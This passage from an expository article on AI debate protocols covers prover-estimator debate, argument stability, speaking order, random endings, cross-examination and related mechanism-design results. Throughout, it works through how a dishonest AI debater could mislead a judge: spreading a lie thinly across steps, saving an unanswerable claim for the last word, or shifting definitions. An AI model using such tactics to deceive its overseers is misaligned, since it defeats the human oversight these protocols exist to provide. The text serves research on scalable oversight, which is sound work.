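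An honest Bob says the drug certainly works. Alice earns 0.25 at the start and nothing afterwards. A dishonest Bob says it certainly doesn't, so she earns nothing at the start. To stay consistent, he has to claim that at least four of the eight favourable trials are unsound, so on average he gives each of them at most a 50% chance of being sound. Alice picks one and says his probability is too low. The judge agrees, and she earns at least 0.5. Bob could instead admit the trials are sound, but then she would earn 0.5 in the middle for exposing the inconsistency. Either way, Bob does at least 0.25 worse by lying.

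Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with a chain of ten subclaims, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, so he can consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. She is right in nine debates out of ten and earns 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average is zero. It would also be zero if she said "too high".

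| Alice's argument | What Bob does | Start | Middle | End | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of nine trials favourable | Tells the truth | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Eight of nine trials favourable | Denies the claim, gives each favourable trial 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten-step chain, one unknown step false | Denies the claim, gives each step 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-step chain, every step true | Denies the claim, gives each step 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

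Bob beats the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. But the last row shows that he can also gain by lying when Alice's argument is sound. Alice knows her chain is sound, but Bob can spread his lie so thinly over the ten steps that exposing him on any one of them earns her only 0.1. He gains because that is less than she would earn from an honest Bob.

### Which arguments survive

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a condition, ρ-stability, that rules out arguments like the sound ten-step chain. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the combined answer then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors coincide.

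With eight favourable trials out of nine, four must fail to change the majority. If a different four fail each time, each trial fails half the time and the combined answer is always wrong, so ρ is 2. With six favourable trials, two failures are enough and ρ is 3. With five, one is enough and ρ is 5. If all nine subclaims have to be true, ρ is 9.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

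The theorem gives each side a guarantee. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average (0.25 in the drug example), whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, some Bob can keep her average close to that amount times the share of her answers that are right, even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. An unstable argument can make Alice lose a debate she deserved to win, but it doesn't help her win with a false answer against a good enough Bob.

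It also takes fewer debates to get a useful training signal when arguments are stable. With nine subclaims per level, five levels and ρ at 2, the number needed is on the order of 2⁵, or 32. If Bob picked subclaims at random in the original protocol, it would be on the order of 9⁵, or 59,049.

However, many honest arguments are not stable. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work best if important questions divide neatly into those two kinds, and they call that an optimistic hope.

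Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions into parts. That seems right to me, since the protocol still can't distinguish the sound ten-step chain from the false one. Buhl and colleagues also list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things their safety case still needs.

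### How hard is it to be Bob?

In the ten-step example, Bob could give every step the same probability, but usually he has to do more. Suppose Alice has privately verified five of the ten steps, so the false one must be among the other five. If Bob gives every step a 90% chance of being true, she can pick one she has verified, say that 90% is too low and earn 0.1 every time. Bob should have given those five steps 100% and the others 80%. He doesn't need to know which step is false, but his probabilities have to be good enough that Alice can't use what she knows to profit from them.

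Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists by describing how to build him. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice's choices could on average distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts those probabilities to remove her advantage. They show that the procedure ends after a limited number of corrections, so the finished Bob isn't too large. But nobody can carry it out, because each correction requires the true answers. In practice, training would have to find a suitable Bob some other way (a later section covers an attempt).

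The theorem describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound can be large. It contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, because Bob has to consider every combination of answers. For nine trials, that factor is about 134 million. Keeping q small conflicts somewhat with stability, which comes from having many pieces of evidence that can stand in for each other. Bob's probabilities also have to be accurate enough for the small rewards at the start to matter. With five levels, ρ at 2 and a target of at least 95% correct answers, that adds a factor of about 41 million. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need much less effort, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

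### Who has to anticipate whom?

An honest Alice in prover-estimator debate doesn't have to predict Bob, because the same strategy works against every possible Bob. She says his probability for the current claim is "too low" if the claim is true and "too high" if it is false, then picks the subclaim on which his probability is furthest from the truth. The hard part is finding a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer, which depends on how much she knows about the question.

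Bob has to anticipate only Alice's next move, even if the debate has fifty levels. When he assigns his probabilities, he must consider which subclaim she will pick next and whether she will call his figure for it too high or too low. He failed to do this with the five verified steps. In the proof, he can consult Alice's strategy directly, so he doesn't have to work out what she would do by reasoning about her thinking. In level-k terms, he responds best to Alice's actual strategy, whatever her level is.

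The judge has even less to do, because the rules fix the payoffs and the judge decides only a single claim at the end and doesn't have to interpret a concession. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require the honest debaters to look ahead either, because Alice follows the instructions and Bob looks for a step that violates them.

Having too little computing power is different from being unable to reason many steps ahead, though the two limits are easy to confuse. In the debate about x, Bob has too little computing power to find the flaw. Foreseeing every later move wouldn't tell him which half contains the factor, but a fast way to factor x would let him win by following a simple rule. In the eight-number debate, Alice and Bob know all the sums, but a judge of low inference depth can't interpret an early concession. More computing power for the debaters wouldn't help that judge. The limits overlap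 when a debater has no simple rule to follow and has to search through replies and counter-replies, because looking further ahead then takes more computing power.

Prover-estimator debate still requires some foresight from Alice when she chooses her overall strategy. Its guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. A dishonest strategy may earn her a high reward against the Bob she currently faces and very little after he adapts, so she has to anticipate his response to see that honesty earns more. If she does, and nearly all questions have stable arguments that she can supply, her answers are right on all but a small share of questions.

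That is an average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict on a particular one. Bob's right strategy also depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways. Li and colleagues regard this as a much weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the other player does. Their 2026 protocol gives both debaters a dominant strategy.

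## Does it matter whether debaters speak in turn or at once?

When debaters take turns, the second speaker replies to a statement they have already read, so in a single exchange only the first speaker has to predict anything. When both speak at once, each has to choose without knowing what the other will say. This removes the second speaker's advantage, but the debaters still have to look ahead. If there are several simultaneous rounds, they have to reason backward from the last round to the first.

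### One exchange, two options each

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a driver visited a warehouse on a certain night, and the driver did. The honest debater can present only one piece of evidence, either a fuel receipt or a witness. The dishonest debater can make only one attack, either on the receipt or on the witness's eyesight. Both attacks are misleading, but either would persuade the judge if it targeted the evidence presented and would be irrelevant if it didn't.

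Backward induction shows that whoever speaks second wins under the sequential protocol. A dishonest debater who speaks second attacks whatever evidence the honest debater presented, while an honest debater who speaks second presents the piece of evidence that the dishonest debater did not attack.

Under the simultaneous protocol, neither debater has a statement that beats both of the opponent's, and level-k reasoning cycles. A level-0 honest debater presents the receipt, a level-1 dishonest debater attacks the receipt, a level-2 honest debater presents the witness, a level-3 dishonest debater attacks the witness, and a level-4 honest debater goes back to the receipt. A debater who chooses between statements by tossing a coin wins half the time, however many steps ahead the opponent reasons. In the only Nash equilibrium, both debaters do this.

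Often the order makes no difference, because one side has a statement that beats every reply. The toy model of judges' mistakes from an earlier section shows how often. Each debater chooses between two statements, the judge decides each of the four outcomes correctly with probability 0.7, and both debaters know how the judge would decide each one. There are three possibilities:

- The honest debater has a statement that wins against both of the opponent's. This has probability 1 − (1 − 0.7²)², or 74.0%.
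- The dishonest debater has a statement that wins against both of the honest debater's. This has probability 1 − (1 − 0.3²)², or 17.2%.
- Neither has such a statement, as in the case of the driver. This accounts for the remaining 8.8%.

When neither side has a winning statement, the second speaker wins, or each side wins half the time if they speak at once. The honest debater therefore wins 74.0% of the time when speaking first, 82.8% when speaking second and 78.4% when both speak at once.

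| | One exchange | Two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater speaks first | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Both speak at once | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| Honest debater speaks second | 82.8% | 94.2% |

To calculate the simultaneous figure for two exchanges, we have to solve every possible second round before the first. Suppose that with statement A, the honest debater is certain to win against one opposing statement and has an even chance against the other. With statement B, the honest debater is certain to lose against the first and certain to win against the second. The honest debater should choose A two-thirds of the time, and will then win two-thirds of the time whatever the opponent does. A debater can't calculate those odds without working out the second round. Simultaneous rounds therefore require the same foresight as alternating ones, and debaters must also calculate how to randomise.

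### Who gets the last word?

In long debates, the order can matter far more than these percentages suggest. When the dishonest debater speaks last, extra exchanges help the honest debater only if q, the share of leaves the judge gets right, is above about 61.8%. When the honest debater speaks last, the roles are swapped, so the dishonest debater needs a statement that survives every reply, and each leaf favours them with probability 1 − q. Extra exchanges therefore make mistakes more likely only if 1 − q is above about 61.8%, i.e. if the judge is right on fewer than about 38.2% of leaves.

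Between those two lines, whoever speaks last almost always wins if the debate is long enough. If the judge is right on half the leaves, then after five exchanges the honest debater wins 98.1% of the time when speaking last and 1.9% of the time when speaking first. If both debaters speak at once in every round, the honest debater wins 50% of the time, because their positions are symmetrical.

Developers can't give the honest debater the last word, because they don't know which debater that is. Irving and colleagues suggest three other remedies. The debaters could speak at the same time, though this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. They could debate twice, once in each order, and the judge could decide who did better overall. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points for not moving first. The judge would then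 have to award scores rather than just name a winner.

Debating in both orders takes twice as much of the judge's time, but developers can set a question aside when the two verdicts conflict. In the one-exchange model, the honest debater wins both debates 74.0% of the time and loses both 17.2% of the time. The verdicts conflict in the other 8.8% of cases. When they agree, they are right 81.1% of the time. Choosing the order by coin toss has the same 78.4% success rate as simultaneous speech in this model, but neither method shows which verdicts depended on luck.

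Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose a similar check. If reversing the order in which the debaters argue changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably far from reaching the truth. In their model, each debater answers with a number, and the two then take turns revealing true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. Debaters lose more points the further their own answer is from the judge's final belief, and gain more the further their opponent's is. Kovařík and Carey prove that if optimal debaters give different answers, whoever argues second gains an advantage equal to the gap between the answers.

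In an extreme case, the debaters argue over whether a company's accounts contain an odd or an even number of errors. Errors are rare, so the judge always assumes that the ones revealed so far are the only ones. After seeing one error, the judge is confident that the number is odd, after two that it is even, and so on. The last speaker can reveal either another error or an irrelevant figure, whichever leaves the judge on their side.

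A debate can reach the same result whether the debaters speak in turn or at once, and that result can still be wrong. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each debater does best to reveal their strongest facts whatever the opponent does, so the order makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a used car is reliable, and the seller and buyer can each reveal two facts. The seller's two strongest facts multiply the odds by 4 and 3, and the buyer's two strongest divide them by 3 and 2. The judge ends up at 2 to 1 in favour of the car, whatever the order. But if the buyer had ten more facts that would each have divided the odds by 1.5, the odds based on all the facts are about 29 to 1 against it.

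Kovařík and Carey also point out that a real debate might favour the first speaker, whose framing may stick with the judge. (A later section covers measured effects of speaking order.)

### How much can one simultaneous round settle?

The first section covered the class of questions that sequential debates can settle in theory. For a single simultaneous round, the corresponding class is S₂P. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes it as a contest in which two all-powerful debaters argue for "yes" and "no" before a polynomial-time judge. The debater arguing for the correct answer always has one statement that makes the judge rule for that answer, whatever the other debater says.

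If the debaters make one statement each in turn, they can settle the questions in the class Σ₂P, and the second speaker only has to answer what the first has said. Suppose the question is whether a chess player has a safe move. Alice names a move, and Bob names a capture that punishes it. If no move is safe, Bob can always refute Alice after hearing her move, but he may need a different capture for each one, so in a simultaneous round he would have to guess. Every question in S₂P, the class for simultaneous statements, is also in Σ₂P, because a statement that beats every possible opposing statement also beats the one the opponent has just made. Most theorists doubt the reverse.

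S₂P still goes beyond NP, the class of claims a single debater can prove. It contains every question that a polynomial-time algorithm could answer if it could look up the correct answer to any NP question. A randomised algorithm with the same help could answer every question in S₂P without mistakes and in polynomial time on average.

Many simultaneous games have no unbeatable statement, so the players have to randomise. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (2008) gives a randomised algorithm of the same kind that finds nearly optimal strategies, even when each player has exponentially many statements to choose from. A one-round debate with random choices therefore stays within that upper limit, provided the right side wins clearly more often than the wrong one.

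A debate with polynomially many simultaneous rounds can decide every problem in PSPACE, because the judge can imitate a sequential debate by ignoring one of the two statements in each round. If the debaters choose from a short list of options each round, it can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, for the same reason that a sequential debate can't.

Private questions make more difference than speaking simultaneously. In a refereed game, the judge can question each debater without the other hearing. The judge can then decide any problem in PSPACE by asking each debater one private question, which they answer simultaneously, whereas a public debate needs polynomially many alternating statements.

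The name RG(1) has been used for two different classes. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, who proved the PSPACE result, used it for games with one round, consisting of a question and an answer. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020) counts the question and the answer as separate turns, so it calls the same class RG(2). It uses RG(1) for games in which the judge asks nothing and each player sends one message. A reader who confuses the two could mistakenly apply the PSPACE result to games in which both players make a single statement at the same time.

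With polynomially many private questions, the game can decide exactly the problems in EXP, the class that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian with showing that such games can decide every problem in EXP, and Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with showing that they can decide no others.

Privacy helps because a debater has to answer without knowing what the opponent has told the judge. When debaters take turns in public, both know everything said so far, and the debate can only decide problems in PSPACE.

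| What happens | Class |
|---|---|
| Both make one statement at once, and the right side has one that beats every reply | S₂P |
| One makes a statement, then the other replies | Σ₂P |
| The debaters make polynomially many alternating public statements | PSPACE |
| The judge asks each debater one private question, and they answer at once | PSPACE |
| The judge asks each debater polynomially many private questions | EXP |

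All of these results make the same assumptions about the judge and the debaters as the 2018 theorem.

### When nobody can answer the last statement

If the debaters know when a debate will end, the last speaker can say things that nobody will have time to refute. In the four-statement version of the vacation debate, Bob finishes by saying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. He could say this even if it took three months, because Alice has no turn left. A judge who realises this should give his claim little weight. But then Bob has no effective answer to Alice's objection that the passport won't arrive in time, and she could have made that up. If the judge discounts her objection too, the same problem affects Bob's case for Bali. A judge who follows this reasoning back to the first statement ends up believing only what they could have worked out alone.

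Speaking at once makes the last round fair, but it leaves two statements unanswered instead of one. This problem disappears if the debate ends with something the judge can check. In the eight-number debate, it is safe for the debaters to know that there are three rounds, because the judge then adds the last pair.

Demski raised this problem in his discussion with Christiano about how to judge debates. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same probability after every statement. The expected time remaining is then always the same, and no debater can count on having the last word. Backward induction also has no last move to start from.

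Random endings stop debaters from timing a lie for the end of the debate, but they work less well the longer a lie takes to expose. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each statement, so that it lasts ten statements on average. A lie that the opponent can refute in the next statement goes unexposed 10% of the time. A lie that takes five more statements to expose goes unexposed 41% of the time, and one that takes twenty goes unexposed 88% of the time. To expose a twenty-statement lie nine times out of ten, the chance of ending would have to be about 0.5% per statement, and the average debate would last about 190 statements.

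*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* combines a random ending with a score for each statement. A debater gets 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and loses 2 points if the next statement defeats theirs. Suppose the debate ends after each statement with probability p, and the opponent refutes every lie if there is time. A lie that convinces the judge earns 1 point, then loses 2 points with probability 1 − p, for an average of 2p − 1. If p is 10%, the average is −0.8, so the debater does better to concede, which scores 0. If a defeated statement lost only 1 point, the average would be p, and lying would always score slightly better than conceding.

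With these scores, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the victim of a successful attack loses more than the attacker gains. If every argument has some misleading reply that convinces the judge, the game starts to resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if neither attacks. A debater who distrusts the opponent may resign early to avoid further losses. After discussing this with Shah, Demski conceded that he had not made much of a case for giving up zero-sum scoring.

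Christiano preferred to deal with the problem through his rule, described in an earlier section, that the judge stays unsure of claims made too late to be challenged. In a very short debate, this leaves the judge unsure about the original question too, so a debater gains little from a final claim that the opponent has no chance to answer.

This suits a judge of low inference depth, who can remain unsure without working out what the debaters would have said next. But short debates will then settle fewer questions. The judge also has to track how much time was left when each claim went unchallenged. Demski's random ending would make that easier, since the expected time left never changes.

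### What if both debaters open with the same answer?

The timing of the debaters' opening answers also matters, because the judge may learn to trust whoever answers first, as Demski warned. Kovařík and Carey's model avoids this by having the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. Each debater can work out by backward induction how an argument between any two answers would end, and choose an answer accordingly. Drawing lots to decide who argues first keeps the choice of answers fair.

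Debaters who answer at the same time may give the same answer, which leaves them nothing to argue about. During training, both debaters are usually copies of the same network, so Demski expected this to happen early, before the answers were any good. Kosoy replied that a tie gives both debaters a reward of zero, so they still have a reason to look for an answer that wins. But they would get less practice at finding flaws.

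Shah suggested drawing new answers whenever the first two match, or moving on to another question. If the debaters move on, they learn nothing about questions on which they share a mistake. Drawing new answers to the same question can be slow. If a network gives its most common answer 99% of the time and one alternative the rest of the time, two draws differ only about 2% of the time, so it takes about 50 pairs to start a debate. Demski also worried that training would remove the variety needed to get different answers, since most random variations on an answer are worse than the original, and a debater that happens to give the right answer may not yet be able to defend it.

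Shah replied that developers could deliberately choose different answers, then give each debate less weight in training the more rarely the network would have produced that pair. Or they could reward variety early in training and gradually withdraw the reward. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

Another remedy is to let one debater answer first but hide the order from the judge. The judge then can't favour an answer for being first, but the debaters might argue about the order. For example, one debater could say that the other's answer looks as if it was chosen to be close to their own.

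Kosoy proposed splitting the work between four agents to prevent this. Two choose answers and then leave. A coin toss that only those two see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the probability that the judge finally gives to the proponent's answer, and the opponent loses the same amount. The other two agents then debate the answers without knowing the result of the toss. They can examine each other's internal workings but not those of the agents that chose the answers, so they have no evidence to offer the judge about which answer came from the proponent.

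Where developers can put a question in yes-or-no form, assigning sides avoids duplicate answers altogether.

### What speaking at once did in the 2019 rules

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues adopted in 2019, both debaters in each round write their arguments at the same time, read them, and then write their objections at the same time. Each has up to 250 characters for an argument and another 250 for objections. The debaters still have to think ahead, because a claim that looks strong in the first stage may draw a damaging objection in the second.

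Barnes and colleagues worried about first- and last-mover advantages, but they had also noticed an asymmetry between building an argument and attacking one. Dishonest debaters often divided up a problem misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true. Debates went worse when the honest debater spent them attacking such an argument than when the honest debater built an argument and the dishonest one attacked it. Under the new rules, each debater builds an argument and attacks the other's.

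Debaters could still change what their words meant when they argued simultaneously. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the second figure, he says that "between" includes 5, so he meant 5 and 7. If she says that he has counted 5 twice, he says that "between" excludes it. Each defence works by itself, and it is hard to show in so little space that they contradict each other.

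### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed claim. The copy hasn't seen anything said since.

In the prime-number debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument she will attack, so it can't choose whichever answer is convenient. If it says yes, she points out that the argument counts 5 twice. If it says no, she disputes the claim that the range contains two primes. If the dishonest debater later gives a different definition, she can show the judge the copy's answer.

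The opposing debater can ask the copy a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copy would say "excluded" 60% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be "excluded" with 99.99% probability. Answering at random doesn't protect a dishonest debater, because the opponent can then show the judge two answers that contradict each other.

Debaters can't adapt a lie to their opponent's latest move if they speak simultaneously or answer questions privately. Neither can a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, because it doesn't know what has happened since. Cross-examining such a copy provides this protection while the main debate continues in public.

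Cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems in theory. The halving argument for PSPACE works only if a debater can state everything in a computer's memory at the halfway point. If the memory is exponentially large, a debater can only describe it vaguely, so a dishonest one can fill in the details later to suit whichever half the opponent disputes. Under cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any moment in the computation. Because the copy can't know why the opponent is asking, its usual answers work like a fixed record that is far too long to write out. The honest debater finds a false step in that record and steers the debate to it, and the judge reads only the few bits involved.

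Barnes and colleagues report that this raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the questions where every "yes" has an exponentially long proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, and it includes all of EXP. The argument requires the honest debater to know how the copy would answer every question. They justify this by assuming that the two debaters are copies of each other. The honest debater must also find one false step in an exponentially long record, so the result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

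People can't make copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for copying. In one, each side has two members, and one of them leaves the room. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer to suit the debate, the opponent's absent partner reads the debate up to that point and answers the same question. The challenger's own partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from the person who was outside. If the guess is correct, the challenger's side wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a commenter soon found a loophole. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater who expects to win less than half the time does better to challenge at once.

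AI systems can use real copies, but a dishonest debater then has to be consistent with its other copies without being predictable to the opponent, which may be a copy of the same network. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. If they follow a rule, their opponents can work out the same rule and beat it. If they choose at random, they match only one time in three. In Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, a player can toss a coin once and use the result everywhere, but copies that can't communicate have no shared coin. Barnes and colleagues think that debate with cross-examination may have no equilibrium for this reason, and that training on it could be unstable.

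## Can a protocol be built so that nobody has to look far ahead?

Several protocols need little foresight from the judge, the debaters or both. But each rejects some sound arguments, settles fewer questions or relies on checks that somebody must design in advance. Economists found a similar trade-off when they designed auctions and markets for people who don't reason far ahead.

### Rules that people can see through

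In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's choices into an outcome, such as who wins an auction and at what price. It is strategy-proof if each person can do no better than to act on their true preferences, whatever the others do. In principle, nobody then has to think about the other players, but people may not notice that this strategy is best.

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the prize at $10 should bid $10. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and the same person should stay in until the price reaches $10. If everyone plays their dominant strategy, both auctions have the same winner and price.

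The economist Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains why the ascending auction is easier. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, wherever a player might first depart from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. When the price is $6, a bidder who leaves gets nothing, and one who stays and plans to leave at $10 can't do worse. In the sealed auction, a bid of $10 might lose, while a bid of $11 might win at $5. To see that $10 is still right, the bidder has to reason case by case that whenever $11 would win at $5, $10 would too. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason in this way could recognise it as dominant.

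He tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. If everyone plays the dominant strategy, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. The average gap between them was $8.04 in the sealed auction and $3.19 in the ascending one over the first five rounds, and $4.99 and $1.77 over the next five. For comparison, the winner's expected profit under dominant play was about $4. Closing prices fell within $2 of the predicted price 31 percentage points more often in the ascending auction. In an unfamiliar version, where the winner had to beat the other bids by a random margin, the difference was 28 points. But bidders in the ascending auction also watched a running price and usually knew how many rivals remained, so the comparison doesn't show which feature helped them.

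### How far ahead is "obvious"?

Li's standard is too weak for debate because it assumes players can plan all their own future moves. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) uses chess as an example. If White can force a win, any winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win. Likewise, if an honest debater can force a win, any strategy that does so is obviously dominant, however long the debate.

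Pycia and Troyan therefore assume that players can plan only a limited number of their own later moves. A plan passes their test if its first action is at least as good as any alternative, whatever happens at the moves the player hasn't planned.

| Later moves the player can plan | Name of the standard | Example that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| All | Obviously strategy-proof | A winning strategy in chess |
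| One | One-step simple | An ascending auction |
| None | Strongly obviously strategy-proof | A shop with posted prices |

Suppose a bidder values an object at $40 and the price is $25. She can plan to stay in now and leave at her next turn. The least she can gain from this plan is zero, the same as if she left immediately. At $26 she makes the same plan again, and she never has to think about the whole auction.

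Bob's strategy in the prime-counting debate doesn't meet this standard. He should dispute a half with a false count, but if he can plan only one more move, he can't rule out making a mistake later that loses the debate. Disputing the wrong half might still win if Alice makes a mistake. So to know that his choice is best, he has to trust himself to keep choosing false halves to the end. Bob can follow his rule without knowing why it works, but the standard measures how far ahead a player must look to *know* that a move is right.

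Pycia and Troyan prove that each extra move players can plan ahead lets a designer achieve some outcomes that were impossible before, although in single-object auctions, planning one move ahead is as good as unlimited planning. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that even the weakest standard rules out top trading cycles, a procedure for swapping goods, when there are three or more traders. The standard also generally rules out procedures that guarantee a stable matching, in which no two participants would rather be matched with each other than with the partners they got.

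Some mechanisms that meet the weakest standard are still hard to understand. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) describes obviously strategy-proof ways of allocating houses that are complicated even to present, and in which the argument for telling the truth can change from one turn to the next. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), requiring one-step simplicity rules out the counterintuitive house-allocation mechanisms.

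### Designing for level-k players

Another approach is to accept that players think strategically but stop after a few steps. Economists call this level-k mechanism design, after a 2019 paper of that name by Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano.

Suppose a designer wants every player from level 1 upwards to be honest. A level-1 player responds to level-0 players, so honesty must be the best response to their unstrategic behaviour. A level-2 player responds to level-1 players, who are honest, so honesty must also be the best response to honesty. A level-3 player responds to honest level-2 players, which adds no new condition. The second condition is the usual requirement for an honest equilibrium, so the designer must still meet it even when players reason only a few steps ahead.

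Neither condition covers a clever liar, because in this model every player above level 0 is honest. Developers can't assume the same of AI debaters, which may learn to lie during training. A dominant strategy avoids the problem, since it is best against opponents of any level.

### Two-stage contracts in the laboratory

Some mechanisms use backward induction to make people reveal what they know. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth $100 or $40 to the buyer, but a court can't find out which. The buyer declares the good's value and pays half that amount. A buyer who values the good at $100 would like to declare $40, so the contract lets the seller dispute a low declaration. If the seller does, the buyer pays a $100 fine and may buy the good for $70. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller must also pay $100.

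Working backwards from the last step, we find that the buyer accepts the offer only if the good is worth $100. The seller therefore disputes a declaration of $40 only when it is false, so the buyer does best to tell the truth.

The theory of such contracts goes back to John Moore and Rafael Repullo. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism and found that it failed to make people tell the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth.

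Limited foresight may not be the main reason. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines made people retaliate against justified disputes. In the example, a buyer who has just paid $100 for lying can refuse the offer at $70. The buyer gives up a $30 gain, but the seller has to pay a fine instead of receiving one. A seller who expects this will not dispute the lie. Fehr and colleagues designed a mechanism that took retaliation into account, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling.

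AI debaters that care only about winning have no reason to give up reward to get revenge. But a debater that expects the judge to reject a valid objection may keep quiet for much the same reason as the seller.

In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) tried a two-stage mechanism in which the parties report simultaneously. Their theory needs players to start out expecting each other to reason sensibly. Unlike backward induction, it doesn't need them to keep expecting this after a surprising move. In their experiments, the mechanism worked well whether or not the parties had complete information. Chen and colleagues also report that it outperformed various earlier mechanisms in efficiency and truth-telling, and that people were willing to use it when given the choice.

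This is encouraging for simultaneous speech, but the people in such experiments report what they already know, whereas debaters have to find an argument. Taking turns can also work if the mechanism is short. *Price & Choose* (2022) cites laboratory evidence that backward induction predicted people's behaviour well in one short mechanism.

### A debate that checks parts at random

In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't have to find Alice's mistake or predict what she will do next. Earlier, this protocol appeared in an example about 99 published papers. Its full rules are:

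1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She divides the question into parts and answers each one. Under a combining rule fixed before the debate, these answers must give her answer to the whole question, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her combined answer is to mistakes in the parts. If the result exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate returns to step 2 with that part.
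5. After d divisions, the judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

To calculate sensitivity, Bob gives each part a weight. Any set of mistakes that would reverse the combined answer must weigh at least 1, and he makes the total weight as small as possible. That total is the sensitivity, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity.

For example, suppose a restaurant counts as safe if its kitchen passed inspection and at least two of three food samples are clean. Alice says that the kitchen passed and all three samples are clean. A mistake about the inspection would reverse the answer by itself, so the inspection gets a weight of 1. Reversing the answer through the samples would take two mistakes, so each sample gets a weight of ½. Bob divides each weight by the total of 2.5, so he picks the inspection 40% of the time and each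 sample 20% of the time.

If the restaurant is unsafe, Alice must be wrong about the inspection or about at least two samples. Either way, Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a false part. If he picked all four parts equally often, he would find a false claim about the inspection only 25% of the time.

The same argument applies at every level. Whenever Alice's answer is wrong, the parts she has answered wrongly have a combined weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. With three levels like the one in the example, this minimum is about one run in 16. If Alice is right, she wins every run whatever Bob does, provided she can keep every division within the limit and answer every part correctly.

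#### Who has to do what

Alice doesn't have to predict Bob, but she must choose divisions whose parts she can divide again within the limit, until she reaches questions the judge can answer. Bob doesn't have to look ahead or know which of Alice's answers are false. The judge answers one question per run and draws no inference from silence, because neither debater can end a run by conceding.

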